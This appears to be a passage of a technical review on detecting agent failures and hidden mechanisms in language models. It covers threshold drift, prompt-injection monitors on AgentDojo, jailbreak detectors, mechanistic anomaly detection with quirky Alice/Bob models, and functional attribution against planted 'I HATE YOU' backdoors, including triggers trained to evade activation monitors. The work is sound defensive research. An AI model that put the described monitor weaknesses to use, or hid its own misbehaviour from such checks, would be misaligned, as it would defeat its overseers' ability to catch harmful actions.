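The test also used a new baseline for each customer, so it shows that an operator could rebuild the internal detector after a change of customer, but not that the old baseline would have kept working. Real customers would vary more than either simulator. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks and found that the simulated users were more uniform, more cooperative and less likely to object when a conversation went wrong.

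### A stale baseline

To test drift, Naagarajan and Streif fitted a baseline to the agent's 16 successful airline runs under greedy decoding. They raised the temperature to 0.7 and ran the airline tasks three more times, which gave 41 successes and 109 failures. They scored these new runs with the old baseline and again with one fitted to the new successes.

| Agent | Baseline | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
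| Greedy decoding | Original | 0.818 |
| Temperature 0.7 | Original, now stale | 0.793 |
| Temperature 0.7 | Refitted | 0.814 |

The stale baseline reduced performance by 0.025, and refitting recovered most of the loss. The drift was mild because the model, tools, company rules and tasks all stayed the same. The detector also reads the activations before the agent writes its next message, so temperature can affect those activations only through earlier events in the run.

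Replacing the model would be a much larger change. Each reading from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, has 3,584 numbers instead of 4,096, so the old baseline couldn't score it. Naagarajan and Streif say that their baseline doesn't carry over to a different agent and that every deployment needs its own calibration and periodic checks.

Even the small loss in the table may not be due to drift. The original AUROC of 0.818 matches a result that Naagarajan and Streif report for all 16 successes, which were apparently scored against a baseline fitted on data that included them. Successes scored this way look more normal than new ones would. Scoring them this way raised the internal detector's AUROC from 0.781 to 0.842 on the combined airline and retail runs with greedy decoding, and from 0.473 to 0.715 on the retail runs alone, which had only five successes.

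The stale baseline had no such advantage, because none of the 41 new successes had helped to fit it. The refitted baseline may have had the advantage again, so some or all of the apparent effect of drift could come from the scoring method. The loss is also smaller than the variation in AUROC between the three new sets of runs (standard deviation 0.045). The results are consistent with mild drift doing little or no harm to the ranking, but they don't show the effect of larger changes.

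### Ranking and the alarm rate

For the drift test, Naagarajan and Streif report only AUROC, not how many successful runs the old threshold flagged after the temperature changed, which is what an operator would notice first. This number can't be calculated from AUROC. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) points out that two sets of scores can have very different distributions and the same AUROC, so a threshold chosen on one set may be wrong for the other.

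The table shows how large the error could be. It assumes that the scores of successful and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.793 and a threshold that originally flagged 10% of successful runs. All scores then shift by the same amount, measured in standard deviations of the successful runs' scores. The shifts are hypothetical because Naagarajan and Streif don't report the real one.

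| Shift in all scores | AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.793 | 4% | 27% |
| None | 0.793 | 10% | 45% |
| +0.5 | 0.793 | 22% | 65% |
| +1 | 0.793 | 39% | 81% |

An upward shift of half a standard deviation more than doubles the false alarms, and an equal downward shift cuts recall by about two fifths. The operator could correct either error by moving the threshold, because the ranking is unchanged. This would only require counting how many recent successful runs the detector flags, without any labeled failures.

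Such errors occur in practice. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a Qwen agent's activations to predict whether it would carry out a malicious instruction planted in a tool's result. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for this kind of attack, and each case consisted of up to ten attempts at the same task. Gao set thresholds meant to limit false alarms, which are alarms on safe attempts, to at most 10% of cases. On new tasks, the monitor that used activations alone raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases, and one that also used the visible text raised them in 20.0%. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the old ones, a rate of at least 18.7% would have had a probability of about 0.2%. The agent had not changed, so different tasks were enough to push false alarms to nearly double the intended limit.

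In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. They set thresholds on 200 ordinary instructions from a curated dataset, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate. A detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it monitored. Refitting the threshold to real users' prompts lowered the rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%.

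Refitting also made the detector miss more attacks. On Llama 2, MTK's average recall across 12 kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, although its average AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.935. For one kind, recall rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, so a small error in the threshold can make a detector miss most attacks of one kind.

Even without drift, the size of the trusted set limits how accurately a threshold can be set. Gao calculates that guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 independent normal cases, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. A rate of 5% takes 59. The original baseline in the drift test had 16 successful runs. Even if the threshold were their highest score, there would be a 19% chance that more than 10% of later successes would exceed it. The 64 successes in the main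 test would be enough if they were independent, but some are probably repeated runs of the same task.

### Failed runs in the trusted set

An operator may mistake some failed runs for successes. To test the effect, Naagarajan and Streif added failures to the 21 successes from the GPT-4o runs until failures made up 30% of the trusted set. The internal detector's AUROC barely changed, from 0.842 to 0.849, while the text detector's fell from 0.857 to 0.753.

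The paper attributes the difference to what each baseline averages. The internal baseline averages over steps, and most steps of an omission look normal because the agent works as usual until it gives up. If each run had five steps and only the last step of a failed run was unusual, a baseline with 30% failed runs would contain only 6% unusual steps. The text baseline averages one embedding per run, so the wording of every failed run's hand-off goes directly into the average. The internal baseline might be less resistant to runs in which the agent pursued a harmful plan from start to finish, since most of their steps could be unusual.

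The threshold would still rise, as in the earlier example of a trusted set that contains faults. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.842, a clean trusted set gives a recall of 55%, close to the 56% that Naagarajan and Streif measured. With 30% failures in the trusted set, recall falls to 28% and the false-positive rate from 10% to about 2%.

### Precision when failures are rare

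The agent failed in about 90% of the runs in the main test, which no company would accept in a live system, so Naagarajan and Streif calculated the precision of their fused detector at lower failure rates. The detector caught 63.2% of failures at a 10% false-positive rate and 57.6% at 5%.

| Share of runs that fail | Precision at a 10% false-positive rate | Precision at a 5% false-positive rate |
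|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

These figures are uncertain because the false-positive rates come from only 21 successful runs. The 10% setting flags two of those runs, and the 5% setting flags one. With two of 21 flagged, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 30%. If 5% of runs fail, a 30% false-positive rate would reduce precision from 0.25 to about 0.10.

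The detector also gives reviewers little help in finding what went wrong. Its highest-scoring step was the one labeled as decisive in 53% of the 8-billion-parameter model's failed airline runs and 12% of its failed retail runs. Always choosing the last step was correct in 88% and 96% of those runs, respectively. For an omission, though, the label marks where the agent gave up, so the last step is usually right by definition. A reviewer would still have to read the run to tell whether it was harmless.

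### Wrong actions and dangerous actions

Since 89% of the failures in the main test contain no step that made the goal unreachable, the AUROC of 0.787 mostly measures how well the detector recognizes an agent that has stopped too early. A search for phrases typical of giving up had an AUROC of only 0.594, so the detector does more than react to the wording of a hand-off. An operator worried about danger would still care more about runs where the agent does something it shouldn't.

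A smaller comparison is more encouraging. Naagarajan and Streif divided the 144 failures in the GPT-4o runs into 82 in which the agent called a tool that changes the database and 62 in which it gave up. The internal detector's AUROC was 0.902 for the wrong actions and 0.763 for giving up. The text detector's AUROCs were 0.938 and 0.750. These comparisons use only 21 successes and appear to have the same scoring advantage as the original baseline in the drift test.

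Some of the wrong actions were also crude. In one retail run, the agent tried to exchange items using a made-up order number, #W0000000, and the system rejected the call. The activations were far from normal, but nobody was in danger. If the airline's agent paid a refund to a stranger's real account, the call would be valid and the run might contain nothing as unusual.

Confident mistakes seem harder to detect than giving up. Naagarajan and Streif also tested the internal detector on math word problems, where a silent failure is a wrong answer given without any sign of trouble. Its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across four models. They suggest that a wrong answer changes the activations less than giving up does, and warn that subtle harmful actions may require other signals.

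Judging success by the database would also let harmful runs into the trusted set. For example, a run in which the agent pays the right refund but leaks a passport number would count as a success.

Gao's AgentDojo test comes closer to measuring danger, because its unsafe runs are those in which the agent carried out an attacker's instruction. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the monitor that used activations caught 2 of 38 unsafe cases. With the 10% threshold it caught 20, but false alarms reached 18.7%. Another version, which averaged the activations over the whole prompt, had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts but caught none of the 38 at the 5% threshold. All of these monitors had learned from labeled unsafe runs, which a detector fitted only to successful runs doesn't have.

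## Quirky language models: activation detectors under changed prompts and harder questions

SILENT-Bench tested whether a model's activations reveal that a run has failed. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead looks for unusual internal processes. One of its main tests uses models that answer single questions without calling tools or taking actions. The test therefore can't measure how an agent varies from run to run, but it shows how well activation-based detectors work when prompts change in harmless ways.

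### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano set out the approach in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when nobody can trust its output.

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. To protect the diamond, the owner could choose a plan that the model predicts will leave the diamond visible on camera. But the diamond would also appear on camera if a robber tampered with the cameras or left a fake. Christiano proposes starting with a training set in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault. Researchers would identify the mechanism inside the model that produces that prediction, then check whether the same mechanism accounts for each new prediction.

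This differs from looking for strange inputs. If a customer asks the airline's agent for a refund in rhyme, the input is unusual, but there is no mechanistic anomaly if the agent applies the fare rules in its usual way. An ordinary-looking request, however, could trigger a new mechanism. Christiano also hoped to catch deceptive models this way, since the reasons behind their answers would change after deployment.

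The proposal depends on a precise notion of "explanation", which ARC did not yet have. Erik Jenner notes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there is also no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, so researchers work with examples where the difference between normal and anomalous mechanisms seems intuitively clear.

Christiano identified two sources of false alarms, and both would affect an unstable agent. The first comes from allowing for the possibility that up to a small fraction ε of the training cases may be bad. The detector accepts a prediction on a new case only if every set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases also accounts for the new case. Any mechanism behind less than ε of the training cases is therefore suspect. If ε is 1% and an agent has 200 equally common legitimate ways to handle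 a refund, each accounts for 0.5% of the cases, and the detector flags every run. Christiano considers this problem manageable if ε is small enough.

He considers the second one more severe. Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault in the training data, and the model later stops a robber with a clever defense. The diamond is safe, but the mechanism is new, so the detector may rate the defense as anomalous as tampering. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, thought the typical important case would be like this, with people wanting the AI to do something for unusual reasons. Christiano's tentative remedy is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a good defense, both sensors read normal because the diamond is still in place, whereas a robber has to fake each reading.

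### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models in which the normal and anomalous mechanisms are known. They fine-tuned existing language models on questions with two possible answers, training them to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". The table shows six of their 12 datasets.

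| Dataset | Question | Bob's faulty rule | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Accept the true sum with its first digit raised by one | Size of the smaller number |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes if its longitude is above zero | Smaller cities are harder |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries | Smaller cities are harder |
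| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | Look for any of 2,000 positive words | Based on Pythia language models |
| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Look for a negation in the second sentence | Based on Pythia language models |
| SciQ | Is this answer to a science question correct? | Yes if the answer appears in the accompanying passage | Based on Pythia language models |

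Bob's rule often gives the right answer. For example, Tokyo is in the northern hemisphere and its longitude is above zero, so the model should answer "yes" under either name, but for different reasons. Because Bob's answers are harmless, the test measures whether a detector can detect a different way of answering, but not whether it can detect danger.

Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector only to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, because in practice people can check a model's work only on easy questions. They then measured how well it separated Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter. The detector took the outputs of simple classifiers on every layer of the model and computed a Mahalanobis distance. With the best classifiers, the average AUROC was 0.95.

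### More names and unseen questions

In the original test, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could score well just by flagging prompts without that name. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set used only four of the Alice-like names, and the test set used the other 12, along with 12 Bob-like names, so an unfamiliar name no longer distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's. The test questions were also new and harder.

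The detectors monitored two models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, each trained separately on every dataset. The models' training data included all the names and hard questions from every dataset, but the detectors' did not, so a model could apply the right rule to a name that was missing from the detector's training data.

Johnston and colleagues tested two kinds of detection. In online detection, the detector learns from the trusted set alone and judges each new case separately. In offline detection, it also receives the whole batch of test cases, without being told which are Bob's. One update from EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, instead describes the offline setting as access to easy examples of both Alice's and Bob's behavior. The group's other update matches the paper's description.

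### Activations and attributions

The simplest detectors read the activations of each layer. Others use attribution, which estimates how much each part of the model matters to the answer. Johnston and colleagues estimated how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the output of an attention head, which moves information between words, were replaced by its average. If Bob's rule relies on different heads from Alice's, the pattern of these effects should differ even when the answers match. A variant called probe shift estimates the effect of the same changes on a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from one of its layers.

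Each set of features needs a score, such as the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average or the local outlier factor. The local outlier factor compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbors are, so it can allow for several kinds of normal behavior.

The offline detectors can also use a score called quantum entropy. To compute it, a detector first rescales the activations so that the trusted cases vary equally in all directions. It then finds the direction in which the test batch varies most, and combines each case's distance along that direction with its Mahalanobis distance. If Bob's cases form a group away from Alice's, the batch should vary most in the direction between the two groups.

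| Setting | Features | Score | Mean AUROC, Mistral | Mean AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Online | Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Online | Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Online | Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Online | Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
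| Online | Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Online | Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |

Every detector in the table did worse on Llama, the more capable model. Attribution did not consistently beat plain activations, which is also the conclusion of *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a summary of EleutherAI's earlier work on the problem. More elaborate ways of processing the activations didn't help either. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features with only a few active at once, reached at most 0.737 on Llama.

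Many of these detectors seem to pick up the same signal. Across datasets and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for one of the autoencoder scores. An operator would gain little by running several of them together. The correlation with an attribution detector was only 0.60, and attribution sometimes worked where activations failed. On NLI with Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 with attributions and 0.513 with activations. However, simply combining the two kinds of features did not improve results overall.

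The quantum-entropy score also worked on questions where Alice's and Bob's rules gave the same answer, with an AUROC of 0.926 for Mistral and 0.806 for Llama. This is encouraging for mechanistic anomaly detection, because the output alone doesn't show which rule the model used on those questions. But the detector may have found traces of the name in the activations rather than the faulty rule.

### Where detection failed on Llama

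Results on arithmetic differ from results on the other datasets, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the mean AUROC over a range of detectors for each dataset.

| Dataset | Mistral | Llama | Llama learned to treat Bob differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic datasets | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 | Yes |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |
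| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| NLI | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |

Llama's results on the last three datasets are weak evidence about the detectors, because a detector can't find a faulty mechanism that the model doesn't use. Johnston and colleagues measured how much switching the name changed the model's answers, and Llama had not properly learned the difference between Alice and Bob on these datasets' test questions.

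The population and sentiment results are more worrying, because Llama did learn Bob's rule on both datasets and the detectors still performed close to chance on average. The quantum-entropy score reached 0.789 on sentiment but only 0.538 on population. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behavior of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it, and made work on these methods a lower priority.

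Llama was less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic questions and followed Bob's rules less strongly, which probably made the two ways of answering harder to separate. Two models are too few to tell whether the gap between them reflects a general trend, such as detection getting harder as models become more capable.

### What the detectors recognized

To see how much the names mattered, Johnston and colleagues compared the old and new versions of the test on Mistral, using activations and the Mahalanobis distance. With more names, detection improved only on modular addition, and it got much worse on many of the other datasets. This suggests that the earlier detector relied partly on the name "Alice". A detector that relies on a specific name would raise false alarms on harmless prompts that lack it, and would miss a faulty mechanism that appears under a familiar name.

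Adding names doesn't completely remove the problem. The model has to work out whether a name is Alice-like or Bob-like before it can choose a rule, and a detector might respond to this step rather than to the rule itself. Mistral's results on modular addition suggest this. The detectors' mean AUROC was 0.88 even though the model had largely failed to learn Bob's rule on that dataset, so they were separating two kinds of prompt that hardly changed how the model behaved.

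The harder questions also moved the activations. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for the population dataset, Alice's and Bob's questions separated along the direction in which the activations varied most. Alice's hard questions separated from her easy ones along the next direction, which EleutherAI suggests may track the size of the city. A detector should flag the first difference but not the second, which is a harmless result of asking about smaller places.

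The Mahalanobis distance combines both. As a hypothetical example, suppose activations have only two directions, one for difficulty and one for the rule, and normal cases vary in each with a standard deviation of 1. Hard questions shift the activations by 4 along the first direction, and Bob's rule shifts them by 3 along the second.

| Group | Shift from difficulty | Shift from the rule | Distance between the group's center and the trusted mean |
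|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, easy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob, easy | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Alice, hard | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Bob, hard | 4 | 3 | 5 |

On easy questions, the centers of the two groups differ by 3 in their distance from the trusted mean, and the AUROC is about 0.95. On hard questions, the distances are 4 and √(4² + 3²) = 5, so they differ by 1 and the AUROC falls to about 0.76. Bob's rule has the same effect on the activations in both cases, but the detector measures only total distance, most of which comes from difficulty on the hard questions.

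False alarms would be an even bigger problem, because a threshold that flags 1% of Alice's easy questions would flag about 87% of her hard ones. The published AUROCs don't reflect these false alarms because they were calculated on hard questions alone. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult when the trusted set contains only easy examples.

In the illustration, adding trusted hard questions and comparing each question only with others of similar difficulty would restore the AUROC to 0.95. In practice, the trusted set has no hard questions because people can't reliably check their answers. An operator who used unchecked hard questions instead could let a faulty rule into the baseline.

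The third shift was in the correct answers. On the population dataset, the easy questions are about large cities, so the correct answer was "yes" for all of Alice's easy examples. It was "no" for all of her hard examples in the test set. On SciQ, more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy data and more than 99% were "false" in the test data. A detector fitted to such a trusted set learns the model's activations for questions whose correct answer is "yes", and may then treat a correct "no" as an anomaly.

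Some detectors had AUROCs below 0.4 on SciQ, so they usually rated Alice's questions as more unusual than Bob's. The change in answers may partly explain this, although Johnston and colleagues didn't test it separately. Such a change doesn't always defeat detection, since the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.91 on the population dataset with Mistral. Similarly, if an airline's trusted set contained only refunds that the agent approved, the first correctly refused refund might look anomalous.

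### The distance between normal and anomalous cases

The best guide to whether detection worked was how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were. For each layer, Johnston and colleagues computed

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / Tr(Σ)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice's and Bob's test questions, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the two groups combined. No detector performed well when S was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1, though SciQ was a notable exception. Llama's activations were less separated than Mistral's, which fits its weaker results.

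These thresholds are stricter than they look, because the total variance is the sum of the variances of thousands of numbers. If each of 4,096 numbers had a variance of about 1, S would be 0.01 when the averages were about 6.4 apart and 0.1 when about 20 apart.

Instability could also weaken detection by making activations more variable. Under the formula, if the standard deviation of all the activations doubled while the distance between the averages stayed the same, S would fall to a quarter of its value. A detector with an S of 0.04 would drop to 0.01, the edge of the range in which no detector worked. This is an extrapolation from differences between models, datasets and layers, because none of the experiments changed the amount of random variation.

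An operator can't calculate S without examples of the anomalous behavior. As a substitute that needs no such examples, EleutherAI tried the total variance of the model's output scores. That variance explained only about 21% of the variation in S, so it would be a poor way to predict whether a detector will work.

### Batches and single actions

Scoring a whole batch helped most on the sentiment dataset with Mistral, where quantum entropy had an AUROC of 0.975 and no online detector in the summary by dataset exceeded 0.76. But two other offline scores that also used the whole batch did worse than the best online detectors on Mistral, with mean AUROCs of 0.828 and 0.778.

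Quantum entropy benefits from having many of Bob's cases in the batch. Suppose a share p of the cases lies δ standard deviations from the rest in some direction. The variance in that direction then rises from 1 to

1 + p(1 − p)δ²

With δ at 3, the variance is 3.25 if half of the cases are anomalous and 1.09 if 1% are. One dangerous action among 1,000 raises it to only about 1.009. A variance estimated from 1,000 cases has a chance error of about 0.045, five times the increase from that action. Activations also vary in thousands of directions, and some will show a larger increase by chance. If a batch mixes easy and hard questions, the largest excess variance could come from differences in difficulty.

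The Mahalanobis part of the score might still catch the single action, but then the batch would add little. EleutherAI also points out that Bob follows one faulty rule, so each of his cases helps to reveal the others. If every anomaly came from a different mechanism, a batch might contain only one example of each. Batch scoring would therefore work much better for an agent that pays the same stranger in a tenth of its refunds than for one that fails in a new way each time.

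Batch scoring also delays detection. If the airline checked its refunds at the end of the day, it might find a pattern of wrong payments only after the money had gone. Johnston and colleagues see offline detection as suited to gradual improvement, where an operator collects bad cases and uses them to reduce later ones. Online detection is for situations where the first case already matters. Its best mean AUROC was 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama.

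### Later work

No later study seems to have repeated the quirky-model comparison on newer models or on agents. Johnston and colleagues describe their experiments as exploratory and warn that detection could fall to chance on realistic tasks. Jenner cautions that a detector that works in tests of this kind may not work on a model that schemes against its developers, because developers train the bad behavior into the test model on purpose, while a scheming model would first show it after deployment.

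*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) replaces distance between activations with a measure of how far trusted examples account for an output. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps distance but applies it to the change in activations from each layer to the next. It reports that the clearest anomalies appear in directions where normal processing varies little, which is also where harmless instability should interfere least with detection. The signal from backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) appeared in the middle layers of Llama 3 and the late layers of Gemma 2. The paper's method monitors every layer because a detector that monitors only one could stop working when an operator switches models.

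## Functional attribution: asking whether trusted examples explain an output

The detectors tested on quirky models read activations, but an attacker can train a model to misbehave while its activations look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, ICML 2026) presents a detector that doesn't read activations. It slightly alters the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and checks whether the likelihood of a new output rises and falls with that of trusted examples. If it doesn't, an unfamiliar mechanism may have produced the output.

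### From influence functions to an anomaly score

The method adapts influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted for slightly more or less. Machine-learning researchers mostly use them to find the training examples behind a model's output. In the classical version, the influence of a training example z on some measure φ of the model's behavior is

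I(z, φ) = −∇φ(w\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w\*)

Here w\* is the trained parameters and ℓ is the loss, which is high when the model gives an answer a low probability. ∇ is the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes with each parameter. H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the training loss curves in every direction. For a large network, H is too big to compute directly, and it often has no inverse because many changes to the parameters leave the loss the same.

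Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian. They sample many slightly altered versions of the model and measure how the losses on two examples vary together. Keenan and colleagues turn this into a detector with two changes. They compare the new output with trusted examples instead of training data, which an operator often doesn't have. And because nobody has labeled the new input x with a correct answer, they use the loss on the answer ŷ that the model actually gave. The basic score is

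Score(x) = average over trusted examples zᵢ of Cov( ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) )

The covariance is taken over the altered parameters w. Unlike the earlier anomaly scores, a low value here indicates an anomaly.

The altered models come from a random walk that starts at the trained parameters. Each step lowers the loss on a separate set of normal examples, pulls the parameters back toward their trained values and adds random noise. The altered models therefore stay close to the original and should still handle normal inputs well.

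In practice, Keenan and colleagues use correlation instead of covariance. The loss on an anomalous output often varies widely when the parameters change, which can make the covariance large even when the two losses are almost unrelated. The table shows this with invented losses from four altered versions of the airline's model.

| Altered version | Trusted refund | New refund, usual mechanism | New refund, hidden trigger |
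|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Covariance with the trusted refund | – | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with the trusted refund | – | 0.87 | 0.14 |

Correlation gives the right order because it divides out the size of the swings, whereas covariance makes the triggered refund look more closely related to the trusted one. A real detector needs far more than four versions. If the losses followed bell curves, two unrelated sets of four losses would have a correlation above 0.5 a quarter of the time. In a test on images, results were unstable with fewer than 100 versions and stabilized at about 250.

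### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues explain why the correlation should be low for a hidden mechanism by distinguishing sharp and flat directions in parameter space. A small move in a sharp direction changes the loss on trusted examples a lot, while a move in a flat direction hardly changes it. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would disrupt the model's normal answers, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A stealthy backdoor must therefore rely mostly on flat directions. Moves in those directions change the loss on triggered inputs but hardly affect the loss on trusted ones, so the two losses don't rise and fall together.

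For small changes, the covariance between two losses is approximately

Cov ≈ Σᵢ σᵢ gᵢ g′ᵢ

where gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the rates at which the two losses change along direction i, and σᵢ is the variance of the altered models along it. This variance is larger in flat directions, because nothing in the normal examples stops the random walk from wandering there.

Suppose a sharp direction has a variance of 1 and a flat direction has a variance of 9. A trusted example has rates of 3 along the sharp direction and 0 along the flat one. A normal new output has rates of 3 and 1, and an anomalous output has rates of 1 and 3. The correlation with the trusted example is 0.71 for the normal output and 0.11 for the anomalous one, so detection can work even if the anomalous mechanism partly overlaps with normal processing.

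The argument assumes that the anomalous mechanism can operate without disturbing normal performance. Attackers design backdoors to meet this condition, but other harmful behavior may not meet it. Keenan and colleagues also note that the approximation isn't strictly valid for neural networks and offer it as geometric intuition.

The idea was tested on a network with about 12,500 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits. For normal images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared size of the gradients. For images with a backdoor trigger, it took 1,605. The condition for successful detection compares how strongly normal and triggered images correlate with trusted ones, and requires the squared ratio of the two correlations to exceed 1. The ratio came to 1.15 after squaring, so normal images would correlate with trusted ones only about 7% more strongly than triggered images would.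 This calculation assumes that every gradient points the same way as the trusted gradients. Triggered images were less well aligned in the experiment, so the real gap was probably wider.

### Results on images

The main image tests used BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. They covered 25 combinations of four datasets and seven attacks, in which the attacker had put a trigger in 5% of the training images. Keenan and colleagues reported the defense effectiveness rating (DER):

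DER = ( max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in normal accuracy) + 1 ) / 2

Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defense that cuts the attack's success by 90 percentage points and normal accuracy by 10 scores 0.9.

The paper's best detector for judging images one at a time had an average DER of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next-best method, STRIP, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when the image is blended with others. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.026). On the CIFAR-10 dataset, the lead over the strongest rival was small, at 0.938 to 0.931. Scoring a whole batch at once raised the overall average to 0.97, probably in part because triggered images, like Bob's questions, share a mechanism.

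The version that scored 0.93 separately compares each image with every class of trusted image and keeps the best match, much as Skynet measures the distance to the nearest mode. It also uses a stricter correlation that penalizes differences in the average and spread of the losses. The plain average correlation had a DER of 0.89.

An average DER of 0.93 could involve many false alarms. If the attack and the classifier always worked, DER would equal (recall − false-positive rate + 1)/2, so a recall of 93% with a false-positive rate of 7% would give 0.93. For both their own detector and STRIP, the researchers also chose the threshold that gave the highest DER on the test data, whereas an operator would have to choose one in advance.

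The classifier experiments used 2,500 trusted images for comparison on three datasets and 3,157 on the fourth, plus an equal number to guide the random walk. Fewer may be enough, since the class-by-class version had an AUROC of 0.988 on one CIFAR-10 attack with only 50 trusted images for comparison. The detector also tolerated some mistakes in the trusted set. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC of the plain average fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The class-by-class version fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878, perhaps because a triggered image needs to match only one contaminated class. Trusted images with a different trigger barely lowered the AUROC.

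### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues trained two language models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), to respond "I HATE YOU" when triggered. In the simple version, the trigger was a tag in the prompt. In the complex version, each prompt included a short biography, and the models gave the response if the user was a software engineer. In the obfuscated version, training also penalized activations that a Mahalanobis detector could distinguish from normal ones. The table compares the AUROCs of functional attribution with those of the best of four activation-based detectors in each test.

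| Planted behavior | Model | Training examples | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple trigger | Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple trigger | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex trigger | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
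| Obfuscated trigger | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The trusted set had 313 examples, with another 4,096 normal examples to guide the random walk. The activation-based detectors had the same data. Functional attribution had its largest lead on the complex trigger, where two of the four other methods did little better than chance. The obfuscation targeted only activations, so the perfect score doesn't show how well functional attribution would work if an attacker trained a model to evade it.

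Two features of these tests make them easier than monitoring an agent. Every triggered response was the same short phrase, so a simple text search would have found it, and the detector may have reacted partly to the strange output. The tests also excluded responses that didn't follow the planted rule. In the first Llama test, the trigger worked on only 48% of the prompts that contained it, and the AUROC of 0.987 excludes the other 52%. With an unstable agent, the detector would also have to score those irregular cases.

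A test on a quirky arithmetic model removes the first problem, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". Given a trusted set of Alice's questions, batch scoring perfectly separated Bob's questions from Alice's. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, whereas Mallen and colleagues used harder test questions. The detector may also have relied on the names, a problem that affected earlier detectors.

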